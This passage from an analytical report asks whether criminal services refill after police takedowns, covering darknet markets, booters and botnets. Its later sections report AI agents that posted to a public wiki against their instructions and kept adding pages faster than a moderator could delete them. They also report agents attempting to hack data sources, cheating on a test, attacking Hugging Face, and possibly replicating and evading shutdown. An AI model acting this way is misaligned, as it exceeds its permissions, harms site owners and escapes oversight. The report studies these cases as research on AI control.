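However, that figure depends heavily on one seller, whose income quadrupled and who accounted for nearly all of the net gain. Eight of the 18 sellers earned less than before. The comparison also leaves out anyone who started selling after the arrest, so the true ratio could be higher.

Customers move fastest when they already know where to go. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) traced Bitcoin payments through 24 market closures between 2013 and 2019. Five days after a closure, about 85% of the regular users they expected to be active were trading on another market. About two-thirds of the users who moved chose the same destination, usually one of the largest markets or one that already shared many users with the closed market. Users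 who moved had traded a median of $3,883, against $387 for those who did not. Closures therefore remove a larger share of users than of trade, as may also have happened with the seized booters.

ElBahrawy and colleagues also report that total trade recovered within nine days on average, but this is much weaker evidence of fast recovery than it seems. They used an indicator from share trading that compares short and long moving averages, so it may show a return to growth before trade is back at its old level. Their 24 closures also include tiny markets such as House of Lions, whose closure would not be expected to noticeably reduce total trade. It had handled less than $2,000 in total, compared with more than $1.1 billion for AlphaBay.

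New suppliers usually take longer than existing ones to fill a gap. After Operation Onymous, a large police action in November 2014, the number of darknet markets still open fell from 19 to 12, and Ladegaard found that the number took a little over six months to recover. Sales recovered much sooner because the surviving markets absorbed them. Booters are an exception because their source code had leaked, which let newcomers replace much of the lost supply within weeks.

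### Trust after Operation Onymous

Darknet markets help isolate the effect of trust because little else keeps users from switching sites. The sites look alike, and opening an account on another one takes little effort. But a buyer has to send money to an anonymous stranger and can't go to court if nothing arrives. For protection, the buyer relies on the seller's feedback record and on the site, which often holds the payment until delivery. A seller has to trust that the site's administrators aren't thieves or police.

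In Operation Onymous, police from 17 countries arrested 17 people and closed several markets, including Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra. Agora and Evolution survived. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) compared activity on these five markets before and after the operation. Sales, measured by feedback, fell for about nine weeks, including on the two surviving markets. They then rebounded and were soon about twice as high as before.

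In the standard economic account of drug enforcement, known as risks and prices, police action raises prices because dealers charge users more to compensate for the added risk. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni nevertheless expected stable prices, because most earlier studies of crackdowns on street markets had found little effect on them. Prices didn't rise, and the number of products on offer at Agora and Evolution stayed about the same. Sales fell nonetheless, which suggests that buyers held back out of caution. Buyers also concentrated their purchases on fewer sellers, which fits a retreat to people they already trusted. However, sellers may have kept the price and sent less or weaker product, which would not appear in the listings.

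Few sellers visibly moved. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on Agora or Evolution under a recognisable name after four weeks, and 8% after twelve. Among sellers already active on both closed and surviving markets, 86% were still selling after four weeks. Having a second outlet therefore made a great difference, although some of the missing sellers may have changed their names or gone to smaller markets. That possibility also helps to explain why this result differs from the rapid migration that ElBahrawy and colleagues found, since they tracked payments, including those of buyers, and did not rely on sellers keeping their names.

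Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on patchy copies of the markets' pages, which ruled out a formal statistical test. Sales had also been rising before the operation, so displacement can't be separated from growth in their sales figures. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* applies a formal test to monthly counts of seller names on 39 markets between October 2013 and November 2015. It estimates an immediate loss of 627 sellers after Onymous but no significant change in the rate of growth. Taken literally, this means seller numbers recovered only because the trade was growing, and stayed about 627 below the level they would otherwise have reached. The recovery would then have been complete by the usual standard and close to zero by the displacement ratio.

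Administrators can also damage trust in their own markets. Evolution's administrators closed it in an exit scam in March 2015. According to the same analysis, the loss afterward was 910 sellers, more than after an operation by 17 countries.

### Operation Bayonet: using displacement as a trap

By 2017 police expected users of a closed market to move to another one. Europol's director, Wainwright, told The Cipher Brief that new sites had replaced closed ones almost immediately, so police decided to exploit this. Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, one of the leading markets, in June 2017. In early July the FBI shut down AlphaBay, the largest, without saying it was responsible. Many AlphaBay users fled to Hansa, where police had switched off the site's encryption and were reading their messages.

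Police ran Hansa for 27 days before announcing the operation on 20 July. According to IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), they monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses. It is less clear how many people fled to Hansa. The Next Web reports that active sellers rose from 1,000 to 8,000 a day, but also that Hansa had just over 1,700 sellers, so the daily figures probably refer to users of all kinds.

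Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, searched other markets for the user names and encryption keys of all 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the new market leader, in July and August. Half of the sellers had come from AlphaBay, 8% had used both AlphaBay and Hansa, 2% had used only Hansa, and the other 40% had no traceable past. (The paper's text puts AlphaBay's share at 40%, but its chart and its count of 131 traceable sellers fit 50%.)

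When AlphaBay closed, its sellers moved immediately to Dream Market, and two-thirds of all traceable sellers kept their name and key. After the Hansa announcement, the number of arrivals from Hansa stopped growing, while sellers with no history kept arriving. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of these were old sellers who had abandoned their identities. If so, police had harmed them in a way an ordinary takedown doesn't, because a seller who starts afresh loses the reputation that brings in customers.

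There are simpler explanations for some of this. Arrivals from AlphaBay would have stopped in late July anyway, once the sellers who wanted to move had done so. Hansa was also much smaller, with about 1,700 sellers against the 40,000 that US officials counted on AlphaBay, so we would expect few arrivals from it. There is also no figure for the share of new sellers who have no traceable past in a normal month, and some of the 40% were probably real beginners.

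Longer-term evidence also points to a lasting change among sellers. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2023) used Bitcoin payments from 31 markets to find people who traded on several markets at once. The number of sellers who did so fell by 97% after Bayonet and stayed low until the data ended in early 2021. Buyers recovered quickly, and more of them began to use several markets.

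Sellers may well have decided that selling on several sites under one identity was too risky. They may also have kept selling on several sites but with separate wallets or other currencies, which would make them look like different people or disappear from the data. The share of sellers on several markets had already halved before Bayonet, as AlphaBay came to dominate the trade.

Buyers did not stay away for long. *An archetypal drug market*, by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that the drug market Archetyp had more than half a million users when police closed it in June 2025. Bayonet seems to have changed how sellers worked without ending demand or the supply of new sites. Comparing Onymous with Bayonet supports the view that distrust slows refilling, but Bayonet also closed two leading markets within weeks, so the loss of trust is hard to separate from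 the loss of capacity.

Displacement may be predictable enough to help police. Frightened users gather where others are gathering, so police who know the likely destination can get there first. The equivalent for malware would be to infiltrate the most likely successor before shutting down the leading operation. The National Crime Agency's fake booters come closest to this.

### Free people and shared suppliers

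Servers are easier to replace than the people who know how to run them. Trickbot's operators could revive Emotet in 2021 because they were still at large and controlled infected machines from which to rebuild it. Most sellers on the markets closed by Operation Onymous were also still at large, since the police had mainly targeted administrators and servers.

An arrest can also influence people the police never approach, if they hear about it. Chan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on the Dark*, studied the arrest of a major dealer on Silk Road 2 in the first half of 2014, using Agora and Evolution for comparison. After the arrest, Silk Road 2's total sales, sales per seller and number of active sellers were all lower than expected from the comparison markets. Sellers in other countries also cut back, and small or recent sellers reacted most. By contrast, rivals' combined income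 rose after the secret arrest of HollandOnline. Publicity seems to explain the difference, although the markets and dates differ too. Chan and colleagues found no sign that sellers had moved to the other markets, but any buyers who moved would have raised sales there and made the fall on Silk Road 2 look larger than it was.

Police might also limit refilling by targeting the largest sellers. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues found that 5% of sellers received 81% of all sellers' revenue, so removing a few hundred people might do more than closing a market with thousands. Police would have to remove many of them at about the same time, because otherwise the remaining large sellers could expand, as HollandOnline's rivals seem to have done.

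Shared services are good targets only if customers have no alternative. Many malware operators relied on the bulletproof host Virtualine, but other hosts were ready to take them, so its seizure probably disrupted them only briefly. Spammers who sold pills and fake watches had no such alternative when Visa tightened its rules for merchants, because most of their buyers paid by card. When few suppliers can replace a service, $\varepsilon$ is low for everyone who depends on it, including the rivals who would otherwise expand.

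### What ecology adds

In ecology, a species' niche is the conditions and resources that allow it to survive. Competitors can limit a species to only part of its niche. If a dominant species disappears, weaker competitors often expand into the space it held, which ecologists call competitive release. In a textbook example from the Scottish coast, a small barnacle lives only high on the rocks because a larger species crowds it out below. When researchers removed the larger species, the small one also survived lower down.

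For a botnet, the niche consists of customers, infected machines, money and suppliers. The comparison helps explain why a botnet's successor has often existed for some time before the takedown, as Pikabot had before Qakbot's. It also suggests that the rivals whose needs are most similar to those of the removed botnet should gain the most. Pikabot could use Qakbot's email distributors, whereas Raspberry Robin, which had spread through USB sticks, had little use for them. Even a large rival may gain little from the leader's removal if it occupies a different niche.

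The ecological comparison fits criminals less well when they make choices. Unlike a barnacle, a drug seller can learn why his neighbour vanished, and if he reads that police were running the Hansa market, he may change his name or quit. Criminals also coordinate, and two-thirds of a closed market's migrating users can settle on the same destination within days. They can change the niche too, as Qakbot's alleged leader did when he replaced his botnet with phone calls to employees. Another difference is that some of Emotet's successors had been its customers, so the same groups both used its service and competed for its niche.

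A takedown can also change the size of the niche it clears. Competitive release assumes that the resources remain after the dominant species has gone. But a takedown that makes customers distrust every supplier reduces demand, at least for a while, which would explain why sales on Agora and Evolution fell even though police had left both markets alone.

### Does refilling make a takedown pointless?

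Suppose a criminal service causes 100 units of harm a week. A takedown cuts this to 60, and harm then rises steadily back to 100 over six weeks. Although the gap closes completely, the takedown prevents 120 units (half of 40 × 6), or 1.2 weeks of normal harm. If police repeat it every 12 weeks with equal effect, they prevent 120 of every 1,200 units, or 10%.

Some real effects have been larger. After the seizure of 15 booter sites in 2018, attacks were an estimated 32% below the expected level for ten weeks, a reduction equal to 3.2 weeks of expected attacks. Part of that drop may have been a Christmas lull, but even half of it would be worthwhile if the operation was cheap.

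The 10% depends on every takedown working as well as the one before, which is doubtful. The second wave of booter seizures, in May 2023, had no measurable effect, although it was also smaller. Here is what four takedowns would prevent over 48 weeks under different assumptions:

| What happens after the first takedown | Harm prevented | Share of 4,800 units |
|---|---|---|
| Each has the same effect | 480 | 10% |
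| Each has half the effect of the one before | 225 | 4.7% |
| Later ones have no effect | 120 | 2.5% |
| Same effect, but harm settles 2 units higher after each recovery | 288 | 6% |

If the effect keeps halving, all future takedowns together can prevent at most 240 units. Under the assumption in the last row, takedowns would eventually do more harm than good. By the sixth takedown, the extra harm in each 12-week cycle would exceed the 120 units prevented.

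Takedowns may also have a greater effect when one follows another. Closing Hansa was probably more damaging because AlphaBay's users had just moved there. Operators who rebuild can leave new evidence, as German police argued after their second strike against StealC. A gap can also refill in one respect but not in another, as when the number of claimed ransomware attacks recovered but payments didn't.

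Delayed harm needs separate treatment because the sum counts all missing harm as prevented. A teenager who can't attack an opponent tonight probably won't do so six weeks later, but a ransomware gang that already has access to a company may wait until it has a new brand. Some of the surge in drug sales after Onymous could also be purchases that buyers had put off, and a study that stopped after nine weeks would have counted those as prevented.

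The most serious objection to takedowns is that they leave behind criminals who are harder to stop. Police tend to reach the services with the weakest protection, so the survivors are better defended on average even if nobody learns anything. Criminals also learn. After the police operations of 2013 and 2014, darknet markets introduced stronger logins, users encrypted more of their messages, and some discussed markets without a central server that police could seize. Booter operators began to leave American registrars, and Lumma moved to bulletproof hosts.

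But a service that is harder to stop doesn't necessarily do more harm. Better defences reduce the effect of the next takedown, as in the second and third rows of the table. They increase ordinary harm only if they also make the service more productive, for example by winning over customers who had thought it too risky. Often they make it less productive, because extra security costs money and a seller who keeps changing identities loses repeat customers. Some of the hardening would have happened without takedowns, since exit scams and hackers also gave the markets reasons to improve. There is good evidence that targets became harder to stop, but none of these cases shows that takedowns raised total harm above what it would otherwise have been.

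## Have AI agents yet moved or been replaced after being shut out of a place?

Every operator and customer in the cases so far was a person. In 2026 researchers also found large groups of AI agents using websites and servers in ways their developer had not intended. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by itself, choosing steps such as searching the web or running code. Developers often run thousands at once, many of them copies of one model. If somebody closes a place that agents use, the same agents may move elsewhere, other agents may replace them, or the activity may stop.

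The known incidents give little evidence on whether AI agents move or are replaced after being shut out of a place. In the two best-documented ones, the activity seems to have stopped because the agents stopped running. That is closer to arresting all of a botnet's customers on one day than to shutting down the botnet. Nobody has closed a place, left the agents running and measured what they did elsewhere.

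### The German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers. Anyone could edit it, but it had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on this wiki, under more than 3,700 names the agents had chosen. The agents had to answer timed series of questions by looking things up on the web, and they were supposed to read websites without writing to them. Many agents had the same questions, so a posted answer saved the next one time. OpenAI has acknowledged the activity on the wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

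The agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May 2026. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. For five days the moderator deleted around 100 pages a day while the agents created roughly 400, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. Some agents noticed the deletions and made backup copies of their pages. Nine times, agents replaced the wiki's front page with their own links and the moderator restored it.

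Those five days come closest to a test, because a moderator was trying to remove the agents' pages while the agents were still running. The agents stayed and added pages faster than the moderator could delete them. It is unclear how much of this was a response to the deletions, since most of the 400 daily pages might have appeared anyway.

On 21 June, people using internet addresses registered to OpenAI began visiting the wiki, and the posting stopped the next day. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. The timing supports that, although the runs could have ended as planned. Either way, the agents had not lost access to the wiki, because agents made a final burst of edits there on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic.

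That flurry is the only sign that other agents arrived after the first ones had gone. Willison suggests that if the agents were in training, the model might have learned to use this particular wiki, so later copies could go there without having visited it before. This is a guess, and OpenAI had not confirmed it when he wrote. Many of the agents' names contain dates, but these don't help to separate one group from another, because each agent was apparently told that it was running on a different, randomly assigned date.

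### Were the other sites replacements for the wiki?

The wiki activity became public on 4 September, and volunteers found more sites within hours. Axios reported at least 14 sites, and Fortune (2026) at least 12. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* quotes one researcher who counted 18 and another whose group counted 23. The lists probably overlap, and Reuters could not verify every claim. Most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, and volunteers have not traced most of the sites to any company.

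A site counts as a replacement only if agents moved there, or used it more, because they had lost access to another. The known dates mostly suggest that agents used the sites at the same time.

| Place | Known or suspected agent activity in 2026 |
|---|---|
| urlquery.net, a web security service | From 6 March, with thousands of requests from mid-April until 22 June; some similar activity up to 16 September |
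| RubyGems, a public library of code | 5 May to 18 June |
| publictestwiki.com | First attempted edit on 11 May |
| DseWiki | 24 May to 22 June, then 1–2 July |
| 18 further sites in one researcher's count | Between May and July |
| Message board inside OpenAI | 8 to 13 July |

The 18 sites were in use before September, so publicity about the wiki can't have driven agents to them. A few could have come into use after the wiki went quiet on 22 June, but the published date range is too broad to tell. Agents using several sites at once resemble the booter customers who already knew more than one supplier. Such agents could keep communicating after losing any one site, without having to find a new one.

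The volunteers' search methods make a later move hard to detect. Many looked for text or user names from the wiki that appeared on other sites at around the same time. This works well for finding agents that used several places at once, but it would miss agents that moved weeks later, received a different task and chose new names.

The best available check is the records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for threats and publishes many of the results. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of scans that apparently came from agents looking for data. Many of the requests sought the same data sources as the agents on the wiki, and they collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. This strongly suggests that someone had stopped the agents or that their runs had finished, because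 if they had only lost the wiki, their use of urlquery.net should have held steady or risen. A displacement ratio calculated from these two places would be negative, but it would mean little because there were hardly any agents left to displace.

Cable and colleagues also found similar activity as late as 16 September. This could be a later run by the same developer, another company's agents, or something else that looks like them. No evidence links it to the agents that stopped in June. The records leave out private scans, so the true volume is unknown.

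The dates in the RubyGems case could wrongly suggest that agents moved to DseWiki after being shut out. In May 2026 RubyGems suspended new account sign-ups after a flood of junk packages, and on 13 May it said that the attack had stopped, according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026). Agents started posting on DseWiki eleven days later. But agents had already tried to edit another public wiki on 11 May, and their suspected activity on RubyGems continued until 18 June. It is also not established that agents caused the flood.

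### Agents that lost one route and tried another

There is better evidence of agents substituting one method for another within a single task. On 6 March an agent was trying to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When its direct request failed, it tried a second route and then a third, each more elaborate than the last. Cable and colleagues also describe agents that tried to hack three public sources after failing to get data from them by normal means: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The tasks had nothing to do with hacking, and none of the attempts seems to have succeeded.

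The clearest example of an AI agent changing supplier comes from a test of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The agent was supposed to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It searched online for somebody offering a free AI model and used that instead, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

This is displacement, but it happened within one assignment. The agent still had its task and its computing power, and it only needed a substitute for one tool. An agent cannot look for a substitute once its developer ends its run.

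### The attack on Hugging Face

The second large incident took place during a test. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many of those that broke the rules had tasks made impossible by mistakes in the test, and they started looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days.

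Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal server that they all installed software from, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The wiki's agents did not move to the board. The board appeared sixteen days after the wiki went quiet, but the two groups had different tasks. OpenAI told Reuters the incidents were unrelated, and Von Arx and colleagues also believe they involved separate groups.

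Newcomers kept the board going. More than 50 agents joined in the first few hours, and many more followed when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. About ten hours after the founder set up the board, a new agent with the same task arrived, became the founder's designated successor and went on to organise much of the work. During its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The handover was apparently voluntary, so it doesn't show how the group would have coped if someone had abruptly removed its organiser.

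OpenAI launched every agent for its own reasons, and the board filled up as each batch started. Unmet demand draws new suppliers into a criminal market, but it did not bring in these agents. They are not known to have launched any copies of themselves.

Messages peaked on 11 July, and activity fell as the runs ended. Early on 12 July, a large part of two batches that had started at different times cut off together, for reasons METR does not know. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July, so its response can't explain the cut-off. The remaining agents did not restore the earlier level of activity, and little was happening on the board by the end of 13 July. But METR's graphs stop there, and many of those agents were finishing by then too. Two days is too short to tell whether a group of agents could recover from losing many of its members.

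An earlier episode on OpenAI's systems suggests refilling more strongly. Agents had been communicating internally since May and had shared information through the server they used to install software. According to Von Arx and colleagues' timeline, this server later failed under the load from agents, and OpenAI rebuilt it before the attack on Hugging Face. The July agents then used the same kind of server for their message board. But the agents still needed the server for their ordinary work, so rebuilding it did not shut them out. The episode shows that a place that is repaired but still open can attract another group of agents to the same misuse, which is a weaker finding than displacement from a closed place.

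### Could agents keep running against a shutdown?

In both incidents the agents depended on their developer for computing power. Agents that could obtain their own would be much harder to remove. METR examined a related possibility in early 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether agents could start a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

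METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. The wiki and Hugging Face agents were not rogue deployments in this sense, because OpenAI had launched them, though it had not authorised their behaviour.

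The conclusion rests partly on an exercise in which David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. He found weaknesses in the monitoring but estimated that a model taking harmful actions would be caught within days, or at most weeks, because it would have to take so many. The company could then undo most of the damage. To survive longer, agents would have to get a long series of steps right, and in METR's tests they made obvious mistakes. They also seemed poor at earning money, which agents without a developer would need to buy computing power. In each of four runs, Opus 4.7 got $5,000 and four days of internet access, and it earned nothing.

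METR's finding is more than half a year old, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The finding also concerns a company determined to find and stop the agents. It doesn't cover agents running on scattered machines outside any company, where no single organisation could switch them off.

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether a model can copy itself onto new machines. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, cover 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining computing power, copying the model's files and keeping the copy running. The best of five models succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the groups, but in only nine when the institute counted just the hardest version of each task. Models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that keep running. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates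 on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

These scores predate the models of 2026, so current systems probably do better. They also measure separate steps in a controlled setting, and a model that passes most steps can still fail at the whole chain. If each of five steps worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed in about 8% of attempts. Completing the chain would show that a model could copy itself, but not whether surviving agents expand when others disappear. Testing that would require at least two groups competing for the same machines or money.

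## Would removing one population of AI agents leave a gap that others fill?

The agents on the German wiki and in the Hugging Face attack ran at OpenAI's expense, so they left no customers or income for another group to take over. A botnet does leave customers and income, as would AI agents that earned money and paid for their own computing power. Nobody appears to have documented a self-sustaining population of such agents outside a laboratory, so arguments about what would replace one are based on tests of separate skills, mathematical models and fiction.

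An agent could spread by copying its whole language model onto new machines, or it could leave the model where it is and copy only its own instructions. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an online essay, discusses agents that run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model work by itself for long periods. The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, whereas a large model takes up a terabyte or more. To copy itself, the agent rents a server, installs OpenClaw, uploads its text files and starts the program, which then sends its questions to an AI company's model over the internet. According to the essay, the models available in March 2026 could easily manage every technical step. Paying for the server and the model is harder.

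### What would the agents live on?

AI agents could earn money from crime or from work. In 2024, METR estimated how much self-sustaining agents could earn by taking a share of existing scams. That estimate reflects the size of the market, not whether agents can succeed in it. The agent in METR's test this year earned nothing. If agents did take over part of the scam trade, human scammers could target the same victims again after the agents were removed. Some OpenClaw users have their agents try online gig work, prediction markets or issuing new cryptocurrencies. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, many of these attempts fail, and it is hard to tell real earnings from hype. Employers who lost such workers could hire people, or agents that a company runs legally.

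Agents could get computing power by renting servers, buying hardware or hijacking other people's machines. When agents that rent servers are removed, the servers go back to a hosting company that has plenty more, so rival agents gain nothing they couldn't already rent. But a hijacked machine stays open to the next intruder until its owner fixes the flaw. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and three other organisations built as a demonstration. The worm breaks into machines with GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and uses them to run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), which works out how to attack the next target. If defenders deleted such a worm without fixing the machines, another copy could reinfect them, or a human criminal could hijack them to mine cryptocurrency.

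An AI company can close the accounts of agents that use its model, but different agents can sign up because the company still sells the model to everyone else. Open-weight models have no accounts to close. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argues that such a model would already be on file-sharing networks, where nobody can delete it. Anyone could then start new copies of the agents.

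Finally, some people would run the agents or pay for their work. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes agents that copy themselves on their own initiative from those that people release deliberately, and warns that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to release them. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions Automaton, a project whose creator likes the idea of releasing self-replicating agents. Police who delete a person's agents but leave that person free should expect that person to relaunch them, as Trickbot's operators rebuilt their botnet.

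New agents that arrive after a removal fill a gap only if the old ones had been keeping resources from them. That could be true of hijacked machines, if few machines are vulnerable and each intruder locks out the next. It is hardly true of rented servers, so if a thousand agents disappear and a thousand others later rent servers, the newcomers would probably have come anyway.

### The case that others would move in

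Segerie argues that if a GPU costs $1 an hour and an agent can reliably earn more than that, the agent can pay for a second copy, and both can then pay for more. Segerie expects growth to level off eventually but thinks removal would be nearly impossible by then, since a single surviving copy could spread again. Even if every cloud company restarted its machines, some agents could lie dormant on private computers, or somebody could download the model and launch it again.

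This argument is about rebuilding from survivors. The $1 figure is also optimistic for an agent that runs its own model. In the discussion under Segerie's post, one participant assumed a very large model that needed 20 servers with eight GPUs each, which would cost $3,840 a day at $1 per GPU per hour. Many agents could share those servers, but a single survivor would need either a small model or someone else's.

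A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* made a more direct case for refilling, arguing that copying an agent costs almost nothing and that current agents are bad at holding on to their money. An agent with enough money for 500 million tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) would therefore do better to launch 100 copies with enough for 5 million tokens each than one copy with all the money. If thieves emptied one copy's wallet, the other 99 would continue. The commenter also expected agents to work out what changes would help them operate better and launch copies with those changes, so that the first successful family would soon occupy its own niche and all the neighbouring ones.

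If that is right, removing the family from one niche would achieve little, because its members in neighbouring niches could move back in. But their presence would also leave less room for unrelated agents, so most of the refilling would come from one family, and defenders could look for whatever its members have in common. The commenter thought there was an even chance of seeing such agents by the end of 2026.

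The same commenter warned that removing most of the agents could be worse than leaving them alone, much like stopping a course of antibiotics too early. The survivors would be the ones best at avoiding removal, and they would have the niche to themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly expects copies that evade detection or earn money more efficiently to replace weaker ones. But removal selects for better evaders only if agents differ in their ability to escape and their copies inherit those differences. An agent that survives because defenders overlooked its server has no advantage to pass on. The *Personality Self-Replicators* author accepted the warning for a population that is already evolving, but was less worried about a handful of agents that hardly change.

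Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, describes how a gap can refill without survivors or rivals. Suppose a company lets its coding agents copy themselves, and a few copies start running outside the authorised system. Monitoring removes these so quickly that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every escaped line eventually dies out. The total number of escaped copies can still grow without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding and producing more of them.

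The effect is visible even with a constant supply. Suppose that 100 copies escape each week, and that any ten unauthorised copies leave eight successors in the following week. The unauthorised population settles at

$$\frac{100}{1-0.8}=500$$

If defenders delete all 500 copies on one day, about 446 will exist again after ten weeks. But halving the number of escapes would eventually halve the population and keep it there. A police operation against copies would look successful for a month or so, even if the company that produced them had changed nothing.

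The most detailed picture of a population of AI agents too large to remove is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025). In it, self-replicating agents spread from mid-2026, after a company releases a capable open-weight model, and number about 100,000 by November 2026 and a million by the following spring. Governments can't eliminate them without shutting down most data centres, so they remove the most harmful agents first and start monitoring computing power. Nothing on that scale seems to have happened by November 2026. Ånestrand also concluded that the model behind the later agents was too big for more than a few million copies to run.

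In Ånestrand's scenario, about 3% of the agents have destructive goals. Governments concentrate on these, but their number never reaches zero, partly because agents with other goals become destructive. Removing one kind of agent would then make room for similar kinds to change and take its place, which would be displacement without newcomers. Later, a stronger model leaks and quickly replaces most of the existing agents, without anyone removing them first. If stronger agents can replace weaker ones this easily, leaving a harmless population in place would not keep dangerous agents away, contrary to what the commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* hoped.

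### Reasons the gap might stay empty

Agents that rent a model depend on the company that sells it. *Personality Self-Replicators* argued in March 2026 that only the most advanced models could keep an agent working for long, so a few companies could have stopped most such agents by refusing their requests. This would also have shut out copies and unrelated agents. Criminal markets have rarely offered such a point of control, though Visa's rules for spammers' merchants came close. But agents could disguise their requests, split them between companies or switch to an open-weight model. The Toronto worm already ran on an open-weight model, although only as a demonstration, so this argument is probably weaker than it was in March.

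Agents of one family also share weaknesses. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that a coordinated shutdown, or a failure of shared weights or infrastructure, can affect a whole lineage at once. A flaw in OpenClaw might even allow defenders to disable agents belonging to many people, though its developers repair flaws quickly. A shared weakness brought down the Srizbi botnet, but its customers moved to other botnets, and removing one family of agents would similarly leave unrelated agents unaffected.

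Blocking the purchase of computing power would affect every family, whatever its software. Commenters on Segerie's post disagreed about how hard this would be. One thought the crimes would be hard to stop but the purchases relatively easy, because a population big enough to matter would spend enough to attract attention. Another replied that agents could buy gaming hardware through paid helpers or set up fake companies, and that several countries would have to agree on the same strict rules. A third had just rented three servers with eight GPUs each without any identity check. METR also judged in a 2024 analysis that hidden clusters would be hard to shut down. Identity checks would therefore do more to limit the population's size than to eliminate it, and they would do nothing about hijacked machines.

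Another objection is that lawful users have far more computing power. In an answer posted under *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, one writer argues that runaway agents would have to operate at the fringes of society and constantly evade attempts to shut them down, while improving as fast as the leading AI companies with a fraction of their resources. The writer thinks this is realistic only for superintelligent systems. This is a good argument against such agents becoming powerful, but a weaker one against a gap refilling, since a scam needs no cutting-edge research. Botnets have lasted for decades with much less computing power than Google has.

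Benign agents could take over some of the removed agents' work. If that was online gig work, a company's agents could do it without hiding, probably at a lower price. The commenter who expected agents to fill every niche also thought that most self-replicating agents might be ones people were happy to trade with, because fraud and theft are a small part of the economy. Lawful agents can't take over a scam, but some could repair vulnerable machines before criminals reach them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes "countermeasure AI" among the early responses to a hostile system, and this AI would compete with the hostile system more directly.

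Finally, a weakened population might not recover. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled a population of $N$ agents that work together to break into computers and launch more agents. In each round, the expected change is

$$\Delta N = N\,[\kappa\,p(N)-\mu]$$

where $p(N)$ is the chance that their joint attempt succeeds, $\kappa$ is the number of agents added per existing agent after a success, and $\mu$ is the fraction lost to shutdowns, detection or lack of money. The population grows only if $p(N)$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$. If agents worked separately, the chance of success would be the same for a small group as for a large one. Crawley and Tanaka assume that cooperation makes it rise with the size of the group:

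$$p(N)=1-(1-p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate of a test group of $N_0$ agents, and $\beta$ measures how much extra agents help. In one example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.035, and the population needs a success rate of 20% to grow. It grows if it has more than about 463 agents and shrinks if it has fewer.

Defenders who cut 1,000 such agents to 400 would therefore not need to find the rest, which is the opposite of the warning about antibiotics. But at 400 agents the success rate is about 19.6%, so with $\kappa=1$ the population would shrink by only 0.4% a round, and it would grow again if the agents ran on a slightly better AI model. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and chose the numbers for illustration. They also assume that machines and stolen accounts never run short. This means one population takes nothing away from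 another, so the toy model can show whether survivors recover but not whether rivals move in.

### Deleting the agents and leaving everything else

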